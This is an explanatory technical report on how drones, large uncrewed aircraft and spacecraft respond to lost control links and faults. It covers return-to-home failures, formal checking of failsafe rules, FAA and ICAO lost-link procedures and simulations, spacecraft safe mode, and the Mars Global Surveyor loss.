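*Failsafe Mechanism Design of Multicopters Based on Supervisory Control Theory* (Quan, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) describes a third design, in which a multicopter that loses contact with its hand controller checks its navigation sensors, motors and propellers. If they are all healthy, it returns to base, and otherwise it lands. The design has no rally point or hold. The researchers based their requirements on ArduPilot's documentation and their own experience.

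Return to home is also the usual response to a lost connection on DJI drones. *A Review of the Operational Use of UAS in Public Safety Emergency* (Ray, Singer and Ahmed, 2022) describes a rescue team in Boulder County, Colorado, that used mainly DJI drones in 114 incidents between 2016 and 2021. Return to home also starts when the battery is critically low or when the pilot asks for it. Pilots often used it to help bring back drones that were working normally. This gave crews regular practice with the function, though mostly when they could still cancel it.

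### How return to home fails

Return to home is a sensible default because the take-off point was clear enough to launch from, and the pilot is usually still there. But it relies on a stored position, a clear path, enough battery and working navigation, and the pilot cannot fix a problem with any of these once the link is lost.

**The stored home position may be wrong.** If a crew launches a drone from a boat and the boat moves on, the drone may return to open water. Crews on land also move. During a search for a missing hiker in November 2020, the Boulder team drove a drone up a mountain path in a small utility vehicle to find a launch site with a clear view of the peak. If a crew drove on after launching without updating the home position, its drone would return to the site the crew had left.

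A drone may also have no home position. By default, PX4 allows a drone to take off without a satellite fix, but the drone needs valid home and global positions to return. Without them, it has to do something else, such as land where it is. The pilot may not discover that the drone can't return until the link fails.

**An obstacle may be higher than the return height.** In PX4, a drone below its return height climbs to it before flying home. This protects the drone only if the operator has set the height above every obstacle on the route, including high ground. A return height of 60 metres above the take-off point is too low if the route crosses a ridge 100 metres above that point. The Boulder team's pre-flight checklist includes setting the return height as a critical item.

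That can be hard in mountains, as the 2020 search shows. The ground there rises by more than 600 metres over a horizontal distance of 1.1 km. Ray and colleagues report that a software limit stopped the drone from climbing beyond about 500 metres above its launch point, although the peak was another 130 metres up. If a drone with that limit lost its link on the far side of the peak, it could not fly straight home over the top. Operators also cannot choose the greatest height every time, because the climb uses battery, and a drone under a bridge or a tree may hit it on the way up. Ray and colleagues conclude that flights beyond the pilot's sight need return functions that account for terrain and avoid obstacles.

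**The battery may run out on the way.** Many drones start to return when the battery falls to a fixed percentage, which can be needlessly early for a drone 50 metres from home and too late for one several kilometres away. Shankar and colleagues assume that their threshold leaves enough energy to get home from anywhere on the route, but they say this may not hold in abnormal conditions.

Wind is one such condition. The Mavic drones in the Boulder fleet have a top speed of 72 km/h, a listed range of 10 km and a flight time of 25 to 30 minutes. Flying back 10 km at top speed takes a little over eight minutes in still air and nearly 17 against a 36 km/h wind. The team rarely flies that far, but a link often fails near the edge of its range, where the drone has the longest return flight.

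PX4 can deal with distance directly. Its distance-aware return compares the flight time left in the battery with the time needed to get home, including any climb, the descent and the landing. The drone turns back when

$$T_{\text{battery}} \leq k \times T_{\text{return}} + m,$$

where $k$ is a safety factor and $m$ is a fixed margin, both of which the operator can set. Suppose $k$ is 1.1 and $m$ is 100 seconds. A drone four minutes from landing at home turns back when it has 364 seconds of flight left. One that needs only 30 seconds can wait until it has 133 seconds left. Once the drone has turned back, it keeps going even if the estimate improves, so it doesn't waste energy by changing direction repeatedly.

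However, this protection can be missing without warning. The distance-aware return never starts if PX4 has no estimate of the remaining flight time, for example when PX4 measures the battery itself and the operator has not entered its capacity, which is blank by default. The same is true if the drone has no valid home position. Only the fixed battery thresholds then remain, and PX4 is usually set to return at the critical level and land at the emergency level. The development version, labelled as the future PX4 2.0, adds an option to terminate the flight at the emergency level, intended for drones with parachutes.

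A jammer can cut off satellite navigation and the control link together, so a drone may need to return when it cannot work out where it is. If a PX4 multicopter loses its position estimate and has no manual control, it tries a series of actions, each needing less information than the last. It returns if it still has valid global and home positions. If not, it lands using a local position estimate, which can come from other sensors, such as a camera that tracks movement over the ground. If it has no position estimate at all, it descends and may drift with the wind.

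A fixed-wing drone cannot hover, so before descending it circles at a constant bank angle for a set time in case its position estimate recovers. The development version allows both types to terminate the flight instead of descending, again for drones with parachutes. The older release was more drastic in one case: it terminated the flight if the drone had neither a position nor a height estimate and the operator had configured PX4 to assume that no remote control was available.

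After three seconds without satellite navigation, the DesCert drone hovers for five more. If the signal does not return, it flies back to the last waypoint it completed, using only motion sensors, and lands there. Shankar and colleagues prefer that waypoint to a rally point because the drone had satellite reception there earlier, while reception at the rally point is unknown. But motion sensor errors build up over time, so the drone may miss the waypoint. The multicopter in Quan and colleagues' design avoids that risk. If it loses both satellite navigation and contact with its hand controller, it lands without trying to go anywhere else.

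A drone with two satellite receivers can sometimes detect a problem earlier. A check labelled for PX4 version 1.18 compares the receivers' positions and reports a fault if they differ by more than 5 metres horizontally or 10 metres vertically. By default, the drone only warns the operator, but the operator can choose a return, a landing or flight termination instead.

### Checking that the rules fit together

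Failsafe rules may each be reasonable alone and still conflict. Under one of Quan and colleagues' written requirements, a multicopter returns home when it loses contact with its hand controller, provided its sensors and motors are healthy. Under another, it lands if the battery cannot get it home. Read literally, these requirements conflict when a drone has lost its link and has too little battery to return. A designer can easily miss such a case because the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of rules.

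Quan and colleagues used supervisory control theory, a mathematical method for restricting what a machine can do, to look for these clashes. They first modeled everything the multicopter could do as 27 states and 37 events that move it between them. The events were eight actions by the pilot, eight changes of flight mode, and 21 readings such as "GPS unhealthy" or "battery too low to return". The autopilot can prevent a change of flight mode but not a sensor failure.

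The researchers then turned their safety requirements into 25 formal rules. A program combined these with the model to produce a supervisor, a table of what the drone may do next in every situation. The program removed any behaviour that would break a rule but kept as much of the rest as possible. The supervisor had 784 states, but only eight were flight modes in which the drone could settle, such as hovering, returning and landing. The others were intermediate steps in checking the readings and choosing a mode.

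A supervisor passes the check if the drone can never get stuck between those modes. In the notation of the theory,

$$\overline{L_m(S)} = L(S).$$

Here $L(S)$ contains every sequence of events that can happen under supervisor $S$, and $L_m(S)$ contains the sequences that end in one of the designated states. The bar adds every beginning of those sequences. The equation holds when the drone can always reach a designated state from wherever it is. If the equation fails, the supervisor is "blocking", and the designer has to look for a mistake in the rules.

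The researchers planted three mistakes to show how this works. In one, they left the battery readings out of part of the rule for starting the motors. The real drone could still produce those readings, but the rule gave no way to continue after them, so the supervisor blocked. In another, they added a rule that put the drone into an error mode in a situation where the original rule kept it on standby. Each rule required a different mode, so no mode could satisfy both.

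The third mistake was in the requirements. The original requirement allowed a pilot to order a return only if the battery could get the drone home, and the researchers added a version without the battery condition. A person could easily read the two as equivalent, but they conflict when the battery is too low, so the program blocked.

Quan and colleagues note that a supervisor that passes is consistent with its rules, but not necessarily safe in every situation. Their method assumes that the drone diagnoses its own faults correctly. Their model also treats the link as either normal or abnormal, so it cannot show whether a timeout is too short or a hold too long. For simplicity, it leaves out the ground-station link. The researchers tested the resulting supervisor in a flight simulator, including a case in which the hand controller lost contact.

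Shankar and colleagues found similar gaps when they turned their own plain-language plan into formal requirements. Under the plan, a drone with a low battery would return to its launch point, and low battery took priority over lost satellite navigation. But a drone cannot reliably return without satellite navigation, so the team added a rule that a drone with both problems lands immediately. The team also had to rank three ways of leaving the permitted flight area, because the plan gave them equal priority and didn't specify which response to use if two occurred together.

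They then used two kinds of software check. The first found no contradictions within any group of rules, although the team left checking the groups together to a later phase. The second was a model checker, which either proves that a stated property always holds or produces a sequence of events that breaks it. It proved, for example, that a drone whose battery has fallen below a set level is never in its normal flight state.

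A proof of this kind covers only the property the designers wrote down, which can easily differ from what they meant, as the rule about repeated link losses shows. In the plain-language plan, the drone goes home when the count of losses reaches three. In the formal requirement, it goes home if the heartbeat stops again when the count is already three or more. The team proved that the drone is not in normal flight once the count has exceeded three. A drone that continued its mission after exactly three losses would therefore break the plan but satisfy the proved property.

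## What do large uncrewed aircraft do in airspace shared with other traffic?

In the United States, small drones normally stay below 400 feet, where they meet few other aircraft. Large uncrewed aircraft fly at the same altitudes as airliners, and companies want to use them as regional freighters between ordinary airports. When one of these aircraft loses its link, controllers need to know where it will go so they can move other traffic out of its way.

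### Every operator had its own plan

For years, each operator programmed its own lost-link plan. The plan contained a route, points where the aircraft would orbit while it waited for the link, and points where it would end the flight if the link did not return. Manufacturers and operators made different choices, so controllers could not predict one aircraft's behaviour from another's. That problem prompted a graduate project, George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*, on how to compare proposed procedures from a controller's point of view. (UAS stands for unmanned aircraft system, the aircraft together with its ground station and link.)

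The FAA dealt with each type of uncrewed aircraft separately, in lengthy waivers (Unmanned Airspace, *RTCA publishes new guidance for UAS*). It did not intend the waivers to give controllers lost-link routes (Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues, *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements Terminal Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, 2019). The waivers had no standard layout, so even if one contained a lost-link plan, a controller might not find it in time.

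In earlier FAA research, controllers cared more about knowing an aircraft's lost-link procedure than about what that procedure was. Fewer procedures would also give them less to search through when an aircraft lost its link. The UAS in Controlled Airspace Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Final ARC Recommendations Report* (2019) mentions an FAA study that found 41 ways in which flights by two military types, the Predator and the Global Hawk, did not fit the manual US controllers use. The committee, which the FAA had set up to get advice from industry, asked for standard lost-link procedures for every phase of flight.

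### A standard sequence

In 2020, a working paper for ICAO's panel on remotely piloted aircraft set out a common procedure. It built on the radio-failure rules for crewed aircraft, because controllers already know what to expect from those. Sakakeeny and colleagues report the paper's decision times, and they divide a lost-link event into stages that a contractor, Cavan Solutions, drew up for the FAA in the same year:

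1. The link degrades or fails, and the decision time begins. It is 30 seconds within 56 kilometres (30 nautical miles) of the departure or arrival airport and 240 seconds elsewhere, unless a different figure applies locally.
2. If the link has not recovered when the time runs out, the aircraft enters the lost-link state and changes its transponder code to 7400.
3. In the first segment, which lasts for a set period, the aircraft normally continues along its current route.
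4. In the second segment, it follows its plan for the rest of the flight. It may stay on the original route, divert to another airport or hold at a chosen point.
5. If the link returns, the remote pilot and the controllers agree how the aircraft will get back to its flight plan or onto another route. The event is over once normal operations resume.

The decision time is shorter near an airport, where a controller may need the aircraft to turn within seconds. A small freighter flying at 150 knots covers 2.3 kilometres in 30 seconds. It covers almost 20 kilometres in four minutes en route at 160 knots. Its transponder still sends the ordinary code during those four minutes, so the controller's screen shows a normal flight.

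The remote pilot may notice the failure sooner, but cannot report it by radio if voice calls also travel through the aircraft. The rulemaking committee therefore wanted every flight plan to list the control station's telephone number. The US military had tested both phones and back-up radios between 2012 and 2015. The radios worked near airports but lacked the range to reach en route controllers, so the testers chose phones for all phases of flight.

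The first segment gives people time to react before the aircraft does anything new. Controllers can move traffic flying on instruments. Pilots flying visually have to see the uncrewed aircraft and keep clear of it themselves. The uncrewed aircraft should also carry equipment for detecting other traffic. This equipment might also steer it away automatically.

For aircraft that hold during the second segment, the committee proposed "contingency hold points", which would appear on charts, lie clear of normal arrivals and departures, and serve only uncrewed aircraft. These worked well in the military's test flights, but few aircraft took part. FAA researchers talked controllers through similar scenarios and found possible problems near airports if several aircraft had to hold at once.

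### How DO-400 brings an aircraft in to land

RTCA, a US standards body, published more detailed guidance in 2023 under the name DO-400. It covers eight phases, from preflight to post-flight, and lists actions for the aircraft, the remote pilot and the controller in each. An aircraft that loses its link during its arrival takes these steps:

1. It continues to the end of its last clearance.
2. If it has already joined a standard arrival route, it completes that route and then flies to the fix where the approach in its flight plan begins. If it has not joined one, it flies straight to that fix.
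3. It flies the published approach and lands.

RTCA cannot make DO-400 binding, and Unmanned Airspace reported at publication that the FAA would have to consider it formally before it could become official guidance. Martin Koschel, an engineer at Reliable Robotics who helped write it, expects it to make waivers for individual aircraft unnecessary. Other airspace users could then trust an aircraft's behaviour without knowing its type or operator. His company has a commercial interest in that outcome, but the reasoning is sound as long as the standard route is a good one. According to ICAO's working paper, the default might not suit very busy airspace, where controllers could need a procedure written for that location.

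### Ninety-nine simulated flights into Fort Worth

Sakakeeny and colleagues tested the default in simulated traffic around Fort Worth Alliance, a busy cargo airport on the north-western side of the Dallas-Fort Worth area, close to one of the world's busiest passenger airports. They replayed about 4,700 flights recorded on the morning of 18 January 2022, a day with few storms, and added simulated uncrewed aircraft modelled on the Cessna 208B Grand Caravan, the most common regional freighter in the United States. They chose the morning rush to study the arrival airspace at its busiest.

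From each of four cities, one group of aircraft kept to its original flight plan after losing the link and another followed the lost-link procedure. A fifth lost-link route took aircraft from Shreveport around the busy airspace instead of through it. Eleven aircraft flew each of the nine routes at ten-minute intervals, for a total of 99 flights.

For each flight, the researchers counted what they called losses of separation, which were other aircraft that came within both 1,000 feet vertically and a set horizontal distance. They did this for two horizontal distances, 5 nautical miles (9.3 kilometres), the usual minimum en route, and 3 nautical miles (5.6 kilometres), the minimum near an airport. The table gives the median for each route, first at 5 nautical miles and then at 3.

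| Flying from | Original flight plan | Lost-link procedure | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lubbock (north-west) | 4 / 3 | 4 / 3 | – |
| Austin (south-west) | 6 / 2 | 4 / 3 | – |
| Little Rock (north-east) | 6 / 3 | 4 / 3 | – |
| Shreveport (south-east) | 7 / 5 | 8 / 6 | 4 / 3 |

At the 5-mile distance, the procedure did as well as the original plan from Lubbock and better from Austin and Little Rock. At 3 miles, it did slightly worse from Austin. Shreveport was the only city from which it did worse at both distances.

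The landing system explains much of this. An uncrewed aircraft has nobody on board to see the runway, so the researchers assumed that it would need the most precise category of instrument landing system, which can guide a landing with no visibility. Even that system is certified only for crewed aircraft. At Alliance, one end of one runway has it, and the approach to that end begins at a fix about 80 kilometres from the airport. The direct lines to the fix from Lubbock, Austin and Little Rock mostly avoid the busy airspace, but the line from Shreveport crosses it. Aircraft on that line spent about 29 minutes within 30 nautical miles of Dallas-Fort Worth International, while those on the detour spent less than seven.

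The four routes with medians of 4 and 3 under the procedure or the detour all share the path from that fix to the runway. Most of their losses of separation occurred near the airport, so how the aircraft had reached the fix made little difference. Flights on the same route still varied widely, in the most extreme case from no losses of separation to eight. With only eleven flights per route, the gap between 7 and 8 from Shreveport is too small to show that the procedure was worse than the original plan. The gap between 8 and 4 is better evidence for the detour, because the time spent in busy airspace plausibly explains it.

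In the simulation, the recorded aircraft flew as they had on the day, and the simulated ones took no avoiding action. The counts of close encounters therefore measure how many aircraft a controller or another pilot might have had to move, not how many near-collisions to expect. They also come from one morning at one airport, with a link that never came back. The detour is longer and needs more fuel, which the counts don't reflect.

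### Landing against the traffic

In the FAA's own experiments, controllers could move the other traffic. In the first, by Thompson and colleagues, ten controllers worked in pairs on simulated arrivals and departures at Oakland, California. None had handled uncrewed aircraft before. The researchers built the lost-link routes into the kinds of published procedures that crewed aircraft already use for departures, arrivals and approaches. The remote pilots could no longer control their aircraft but could still talk to the controllers.

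Afterwards, the controllers ranked the situations from easiest to hardest.

| Situation | Median rank |
|---|---|
| No lost link | 1 |
| An arriving aircraft continues its planned arrival | 2.5 |
| A departing aircraft returns without holding | 3 |
| A departing aircraft circles once, then returns | 4 |
| A cruising aircraft diverts to another airport | 5 |
| Two aircraft lose their links in overlapping periods | 5 |
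| An arriving aircraft lands against the traffic | 7 |

An aircraft that continued its arrival caused so little disruption that the controllers handling departures did not regard it as a lost-link event. An aircraft that landed against the traffic was much harder to manage. Its operator had filed an arrival that suited the forecast wind, but after the link failed, the wind changed and the airport reversed the direction of takeoffs and landings. The uncrewed aircraft followed the arrival stored on board and flew toward the oncoming traffic. Controllers held departures on the ground until it landed, and an average of about 20 aircraft took off per run, compared with almost 27 when no aircraft lost its link.

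The aircraft in that scenario was entirely predictable, but the airport still lost about a quarter of its departures. The same problem could arise with the aircraft in NASA's simulation, because they can land from only one direction at Alliance. If the wind favours the other direction, every lost-link arrival will fly against the traffic.

The researchers also tested whether a departing aircraft should make one turn in a holding pattern before coming back, to give controllers more time. Controllers ranked this as slightly harder than an immediate return. There were five losses of separation in the runs with the hold and eight in those without it, and the losses tended to be shorter with the hold. There were too few losses to tell which procedure works better. The researchers concluded that airports might need different procedures, but that each airport should use its own consistently. All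 ten controllers said that published flight procedures were a workable way to tell them what an uncrewed aircraft would do.

### How much warning controllers need

Charts work well near an airport, where an aircraft has only a few sensible routes. En route, it might turn towards many places, so the controller has to get the new route from someone. In earlier FAA research, controllers said they wanted to know how long the aircraft would be without its link before it changed code, where it would go, how soon it would turn, and what would happen if the link never returned.

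*Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements En Route Human-in-the-Loop* (Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues, 2020) tested how quickly this information has to arrive. Ten en route controllers each managed a sector above 24,000 feet without the assistant who often sits beside them. Nearly all had handled uncrewed aircraft before. After an aircraft switched to code 7400, the controller waited either one or four minutes for its new route. The aircraft made its first turn two or four minutes after that.

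The route reached the controller in one of three ways. The remote pilot read it out over the radio, a researcher playing the supervisor handed over a printed copy, or the computer displayed it for the controller to accept. On a scale from 1 to 10, controllers rated the effectiveness of the computer at 9.9, the printed copy at 7.2 and the radio at 4. By radio, the pilot had to read out a seven-part route on a busy frequency. The controller then had to write it down, read it back and type it in, with a chance of error at each step.

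Controllers using the printed copy or the radio took two minutes or more on average to enter the route. When the aircraft turned after only two minutes, many had not finished. Controllers in the sectors ahead get an automatic warning only once the route is entered. Nearly all the entries were complete within seven minutes, though the slowest took more than ten. Controllers were much faster with the computer, but one never entered a route because he did not notice the small "T" on the screen that signaled it.

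The researchers advise that controllers receive lost-link information within two minutes, and that the aircraft not turn for at least four minutes after that, particularly if the controllers have no automation to help them. Two minutes is between the delays they tested. Controllers could accept a four-minute wait but preferred one minute, except when the route came by radio. They then rated the one-minute delay as less safe, possibly because it left them too little time to prepare for a long message.

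The advice to wait four minutes before turning is based mainly on the entry times and the controllers' comments. The controllers' safety ratings were mixed. With four minutes instead of two, they rated their handling of the lost link as safer (9.0 against 8.7) but operations as a whole as slightly less safe (8.4 against 8.7). Only one aircraft lost its link at a time, and its new route never included a change of height. Some controllers also said the traffic was less demanding than their real work can be, so a crowded sector may need a longer wait.

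The table covers an aircraft that loses its link en route, uses ICAO's 240-second decision time and follows the FAA researchers' advice. It shows the latest time the controller should receive the route, and the earliest turn if the route arrives then. The speeds are those of the two aircraft types in the experiment, 214 knots for the turboprop and 330 knots for the jet.

| Minutes since the link failed | Event | Distance flown by turboprop | Distance flown by jet |
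|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The link fails | 0 km | 0 km |
| 4 | The aircraft changes to code 7400 | 26 km | 41 km |
| 6 | The controller receives the new route | 40 km | 61 km |
| 10 | The aircraft may make its first turn | 66 km | 102 km |

Ten minutes is a long time to fly straight toward a storm, and the remote pilot cannot intervene.

Designers also have to decide what triggers the turn. If the aircraft turns after a set time, the controller needs a timer and can only estimate where the turn will happen. The operator also has a harder time making sure the new route avoids restricted airspace. Thompson and colleagues therefore had the aircraft turn at a named fix on its existing route, so controllers could enter the change at once. They got the intervals they wanted between the link failure and the turn by choosing when the link failed. If the link failed just before a fix on a real flight,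 the aircraft would have to continue to a later one to give controllers the same warning.

The first sign of a lost link on the controller's screen is the code 7400, which the FAA has changed its air traffic computers to recognise. In the experiment, the code blinked red beside the aircraft. Controllers gave it 8.9 out of 10 for making them aware of the lost link, although some wanted it to stand out more. The rulemaking committee had already recommended that the FAA's en route computers also give controllers the lost-link route.

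### When the aircraft does not follow its plan

These procedures depend on the aircraft doing what its operator programmed it to do. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout uncrewed helicopter lost its link during a test flight from southern Maryland. A controller who had looked up its lost-link plan would have expected it to return to base automatically, but a software fault prevented this. It flew about 37 kilometres towards Washington and entered the restricted airspace around the capital before its operators regained control and landed it.

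In September 2009, the US Air Force lost control of a Reaper, a large armed drone, over Afghanistan. When the drone stayed on a course that would have taken it out of the country, the Air Force sent a crewed aircraft to shoot it down. The Reaper fell in a remote part of the north. Civil controllers have no such option over a city. If an uncrewed freighter strays from its plan, they can only keep other aircraft away from where it seems to be heading.

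Two military accidents are too few to estimate how often this happens, and both aircraft predate the standard procedures. DO-400 includes recommendations for checking that lost-link procedures work as intended. The Fire Scout's fault suggests that those checks should cover the software that starts the procedure as well as the route the aircraft follows.

### How often links fail

RTCA says that international discussions on standards treat a lost link as a rare event, but it gives no rate, and the incidents that Hobbs and colleagues collected do not provide one either. Even a low rate per flight could make lost links common at a busy airport. If one flight in a thousand lost its link, an airport with 150 uncrewed arrivals a day would have to deal with about one a week.

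How often aircraft lose their link affects which procedure makes sense. Sakakeeny and colleagues suggest that if losses are rare enough, uncrewed aircraft could fly much as crewed ones do, and controllers could cope with the occasional disruption. If even a rare loss is too disruptive, operators will need planned detours like the one from Shreveport, or regulators will have to require more reliable links.

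### Part 108

The FAA's next major drone rule, Part 108, may produce some of the missing data. The proposal, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025), would allow routine flights beyond the pilot's sight for work such as parcel delivery, farming and surveying. Operators would have to report loss of control and unplanned landings, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*. Those reports could include many serious lost-link events, but they might leave out a drone that lost its link, followed its program and landed where its operator had planned.

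The rule would not settle the procedures for large aircraft. It would apply up to 400 feet above the ground and to aircraft weighing up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms) with their loads (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025, *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule*). The freighters in the NASA and FAA simulations fly far higher.

Part 108 would also change who has to give way. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would, in some circumstances, have to yield to a drone. The exceptions include aircraft arriving at or leaving airports. If a drone has lost its link, its remote pilot cannot steer it clear, so avoiding a collision would depend on the other pilot seeing it or on the drone's own equipment. The FAA reopened public comments on this part of the proposal in January 2026. The Government Accountability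 Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

On 10 July 2026, the final rule went to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews federal regulations. It was still there on 3 December, four days before Congress's deadline for the FAA to issue it.

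## What does a spacecraft do in safe mode?

A spacecraft, unlike an aircraft, can usually coast for days without harm, so its designers can give it one general response to many different faults. In this response, called safe mode, the spacecraft shuts down nonessential systems, settles into a stable state and waits for instructions from Earth. A lost link can trigger safe mode, but so can an overheating tank or a power failure, even when the radio is working normally.

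Safe mode is one part of a spacecraft's fault protection. *Fault Protection* (1995), a design guide from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, limits the onboard software to faults that need a response within two weeks or that are impractical to respond to from the ground, and leaves all others to people on the ground.

### From a reading to a response

As Morgan explains, a subsystem such as the power system handles its own faults if it can recover without affecting other subsystems. The main computer handles faults that affect the whole spacecraft.

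A monitor compares a measurement with a threshold. On some spacecraft, it also counts consecutive bad readings and requests a response only when the count passes a set limit. Engineers call this count a persistence filter.

Suppose a monitor reads a tank's temperature once a second and responds only after five consecutive readings above 50°C. An electrical glitch that produces three false readings has no effect, because the next good reading resets the count. If the tank is overheating, the response starts within about five seconds. As with a link timeout, a higher count prevents more false alarms but gives a real fault longer to do damage. Morgan notes that the filter can also give a device time to finish switching on, or let another monitor detect the fault first.

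Sensors can also fail and cause false alarms. Where a false alarm would have serious consequences, for example because the response uses a lot of fuel or changes hardware irreversibly, JPL requires two independent detections to agree before the response starts. Where possible, the response starts with the mildest action and escalates in steps.

### The steps of safe mode

The details differ between spacecraft, but the response Morgan describes typically includes these steps:

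1. Stop the stored sequence, the list of timed commands that the spacecraft was carrying out.
2. Switch off all non-essential equipment, including the science instruments.
3. Put the remaining hardware in a safe condition and turn the spacecraft so that its temperatures stay safe and it has enough power.
4. Change to a low-gain antenna and low data rates.
5. Wait for commands.

A high-gain antenna has a narrow beam and must point accurately at Earth. A low-gain antenna has a wide beam, so it can still work if the spacecraft is facing slightly the wrong way, but its signal is much weaker, so data rates have to drop.

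These aims can conflict, as when the best direction for the antenna may expose a delicate part to the Sun. JPL puts the safety of the hardware first, the uplink second and the downlink third. Putting the uplink before the downlink makes sense because controllers may be able to repair a spacecraft that can't transmit, but can only watch one that can't receive commands. The safe state should last at least two weeks. The main exception is a critical sequence, such as an engine burn to enter orbit, which the spacecraft has to finish before entering safe mode.

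A spacecraft can also enter safe mode when nothing has gone wrong. On 3 September 2026, BepiColombo, a European and Japanese mission to Mercury, dropped the module that had propelled it there. According to the European Space Agency's *BepiColombo begins Mercury arrival with MTM separation success*, the rest of the spacecraft then entered safe mode, adjusted its orientation and reconfigured itself before reporting to Earth. This was apparently planned. Safe mode is a known, stable state, which makes it a sensible starting point for a spacecraft that has just lost a large part of its structure.

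### Why the ground diagnoses the fault

The onboard software has to recognise a symptom, but it often doesn't need to know the cause. If the voltage falls, the spacecraft has to shed load whether the cause is a short circuit or too many devices running at once. Morgan explains that finding the cause can mean comparing hundreds of measurements with old records and design documents. Safe mode gives a team of people time to do this slow work.

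The team also needs evidence, so JPL asks for engineering data from before, during and after every response, and for a record of which monitors and responses were active and when. Ideally, the record includes the reading that set off the response.

People on the ground also decide when normal work resumes. Under JPL's guide, a fault response that has cancelled an ordinary sequence must not restart it. The guide gives no reason, but the sequence may have caused the fault, for example by turning on more equipment than the power supply could support, and running it again would repeat the problem. Its remaining commands may also no longer make sense for a spacecraft that has turned off its instruments and is facing another way.

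Most responses disable themselves after completing their final actions. Otherwise, if a temperature sensor got stuck on a false high reading and the monitor didn't detect that it was broken, the monitor would keep triggering the response, and the spacecraft might swap equipment or burn fuel each time. The disadvantage is that the response may still be off if a real fault occurs later. The response to a long silence from Earth is an exception. It repeats until a command arrives, because nobody could switch it back on while the uplink was down.

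### A shorted power source on Cassini

The Cassini probe had three radioisotope generators, which make electricity from the heat of radioactive decay. Morgan describes how a short circuit in one of them could lower the voltage across the whole spacecraft and shut down the main computer. Safe mode ran on that computer, so another part of the spacecraft would have to act first.

1. The power subsystem detects that power has stayed below the threshold for the length of the persistence filter.
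2. It isolates all three generators with diodes, which let current flow in only one direction.
3. It turns off all non-essential equipment and brings the voltage back under control.
4. It powers up the essential hardware, including the main computer, and sets three flags to record the power loss.
5. The main computer starts, finds the flags and checks the state of each generator.
6. It removes the isolation from the two healthy generators, resets the flags and starts safe mode.
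7. Safe mode turns off the instruments, selects low data rates and the low-gain antenna, and sends fresh commands to the main radio units.

The power subsystem isolates all three generators, so it does not have to identify the one that failed. The main computer works out which ones are healthy later, when the voltage is stable and there is less hurry. At Saturn, this whole sequence could be over before the first sign of trouble reached Earth. The ground team would then have to find out why the generator had failed and plan the rest of the mission around the remaining power.

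### One fault at a time

According to Morgan, these designs are based on the assumption that only one fault happens at a time, and that no new fault occurs until the response to the first has ended. The software treats any other alarms during that response as symptoms of the original fault.

The Cassini example shows why this assumption is useful. When the power subsystem turns off most of the spacecraft, many readings become abnormal at once. If each one triggered its own response, the responses could interfere with each other. The assumption also keeps the number of cases manageable, a problem Quan and colleagues faced even with a fairly simple multicopter.

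The assumption holds only if the hardware contains each failure, so engineers try to ensure that a failed part can't damage its backup or another subsystem, or prevent the switch to the backup. But JPL reports "numerous instances" in which a supposedly redundant system did not switch to its backup, and argues that a systematic search of the design could have revealed the problem beforehand.

If two faults coincide, the software may misclassify the second as a symptom of the first and not respond to it. The response to the first fault may also depend on something the second has broken. JPL's guide sets recovery from multiple faults as a goal, but only if the faults are independent. A fault in something the spacecraft uses only in an emergency is especially dangerous, because it may go unnoticed until the emergency begins.

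### The loss of Mars Global Surveyor

NASA lost contact with Mars Global Surveyor in November 2006, after ten years of operation. NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), the preliminary report of an internal review board, traces the loss to a small mismatch in the spacecraft's memory.

The orbiter had two redundant control systems, each storing the direction to point the high-gain antenna in contingency mode, a protective state like safe mode. In September 2005, operators updated the two copies at different times and entered the numbers with slightly different precision. The difference was too small to affect the pointing, but the team noticed it and tried to make the copies match. In June 2006, they sent the correction to the wrong memory addresses. The error disabled the limits on how far the solar panels could turn and corrupted the antenna direction.

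The damage became apparent five months later, on 2 November, after a routine command to turn the panels away from the Sun:

1. One panel drove against its mechanical stop. The fault protection treated it as stuck and put the spacecraft into contingency mode.
2. The new orientation exposed one of the two batteries to direct sunlight, and the battery overheated.
3. The power software treated the heat as a sign of overcharging and stopped charging that battery too early on every orbit.
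4. The other battery could not support the full load. Both were empty within about 12 hours.

The corrupted setting meanwhile pointed the antenna away from Earth. Controllers had seen numerous alarms at the start of a 13-minute contact that day. But the data also showed the panel turning freely on its backup controller and gave no sign of immediate danger. At the next contact, two hours later, the main receivers detected nothing. Other equipment had recorded a faint signal within hours of the first alarms, but the team didn't discover the recording until the following week. NASA gave up the search on 28 January 2007.

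The panel was not really stuck, so the alarm that put the orbiter into contingency mode was false. JPL's 1995 guide required that a false alarm present no hazard to the spacecraft, except during critical events. It also called for a safe state that would last two weeks, but this one lasted about half a day. According to JPL's *Report Reveals Likely Causes of Mars Spacecraft Loss*, the programmed response did not check that the orientation was thermally safe. The board planned to advise other missions to look for overheating risks in their own contingency modes and to review unusual changes to stored data more thoroughly before sending them.

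The loss also shows how the single-fault assumption can fail, because one mistaken upload corrupted two unrelated settings. The first error sent the orbiter into contingency mode, and the second stopped controllers from seeing what happened to it in that mode. Designers don't normally have to protect a spacecraft against operator errors, so safety depends heavily on operators checking commands before they send them. The board found that the team had followed its procedures but that the procedures were inadequate. It found no direct evidence that years of staff and budget cuts had caused the loss, although it judged that such cuts can increase risk.

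### How often safe mode happens

Imken and colleagues, a team led from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, collected records of 240 safe mode entries by 21 interplanetary spacecraft, starting with Galileo, launched in 1989. Pujari, Imken and Lightsey (2019), in *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft*, fitted statistical models to these records. In their simplest model, the probability that a spacecraft enters safe mode within $t$ days of its previous safe mode, or of the start of its mission, is

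$$F(t) = 1 - e^{-(t/228)^{0.867}}.$$

This gives about 59% for 200 days and 80% for 400 days. Gereshes' *Missed Thrust Events in Deep Space Trajectories* (2019) quotes a similar 60% for 200 days. The average gap is 245 days, but half the gaps are shorter than about 150 days.

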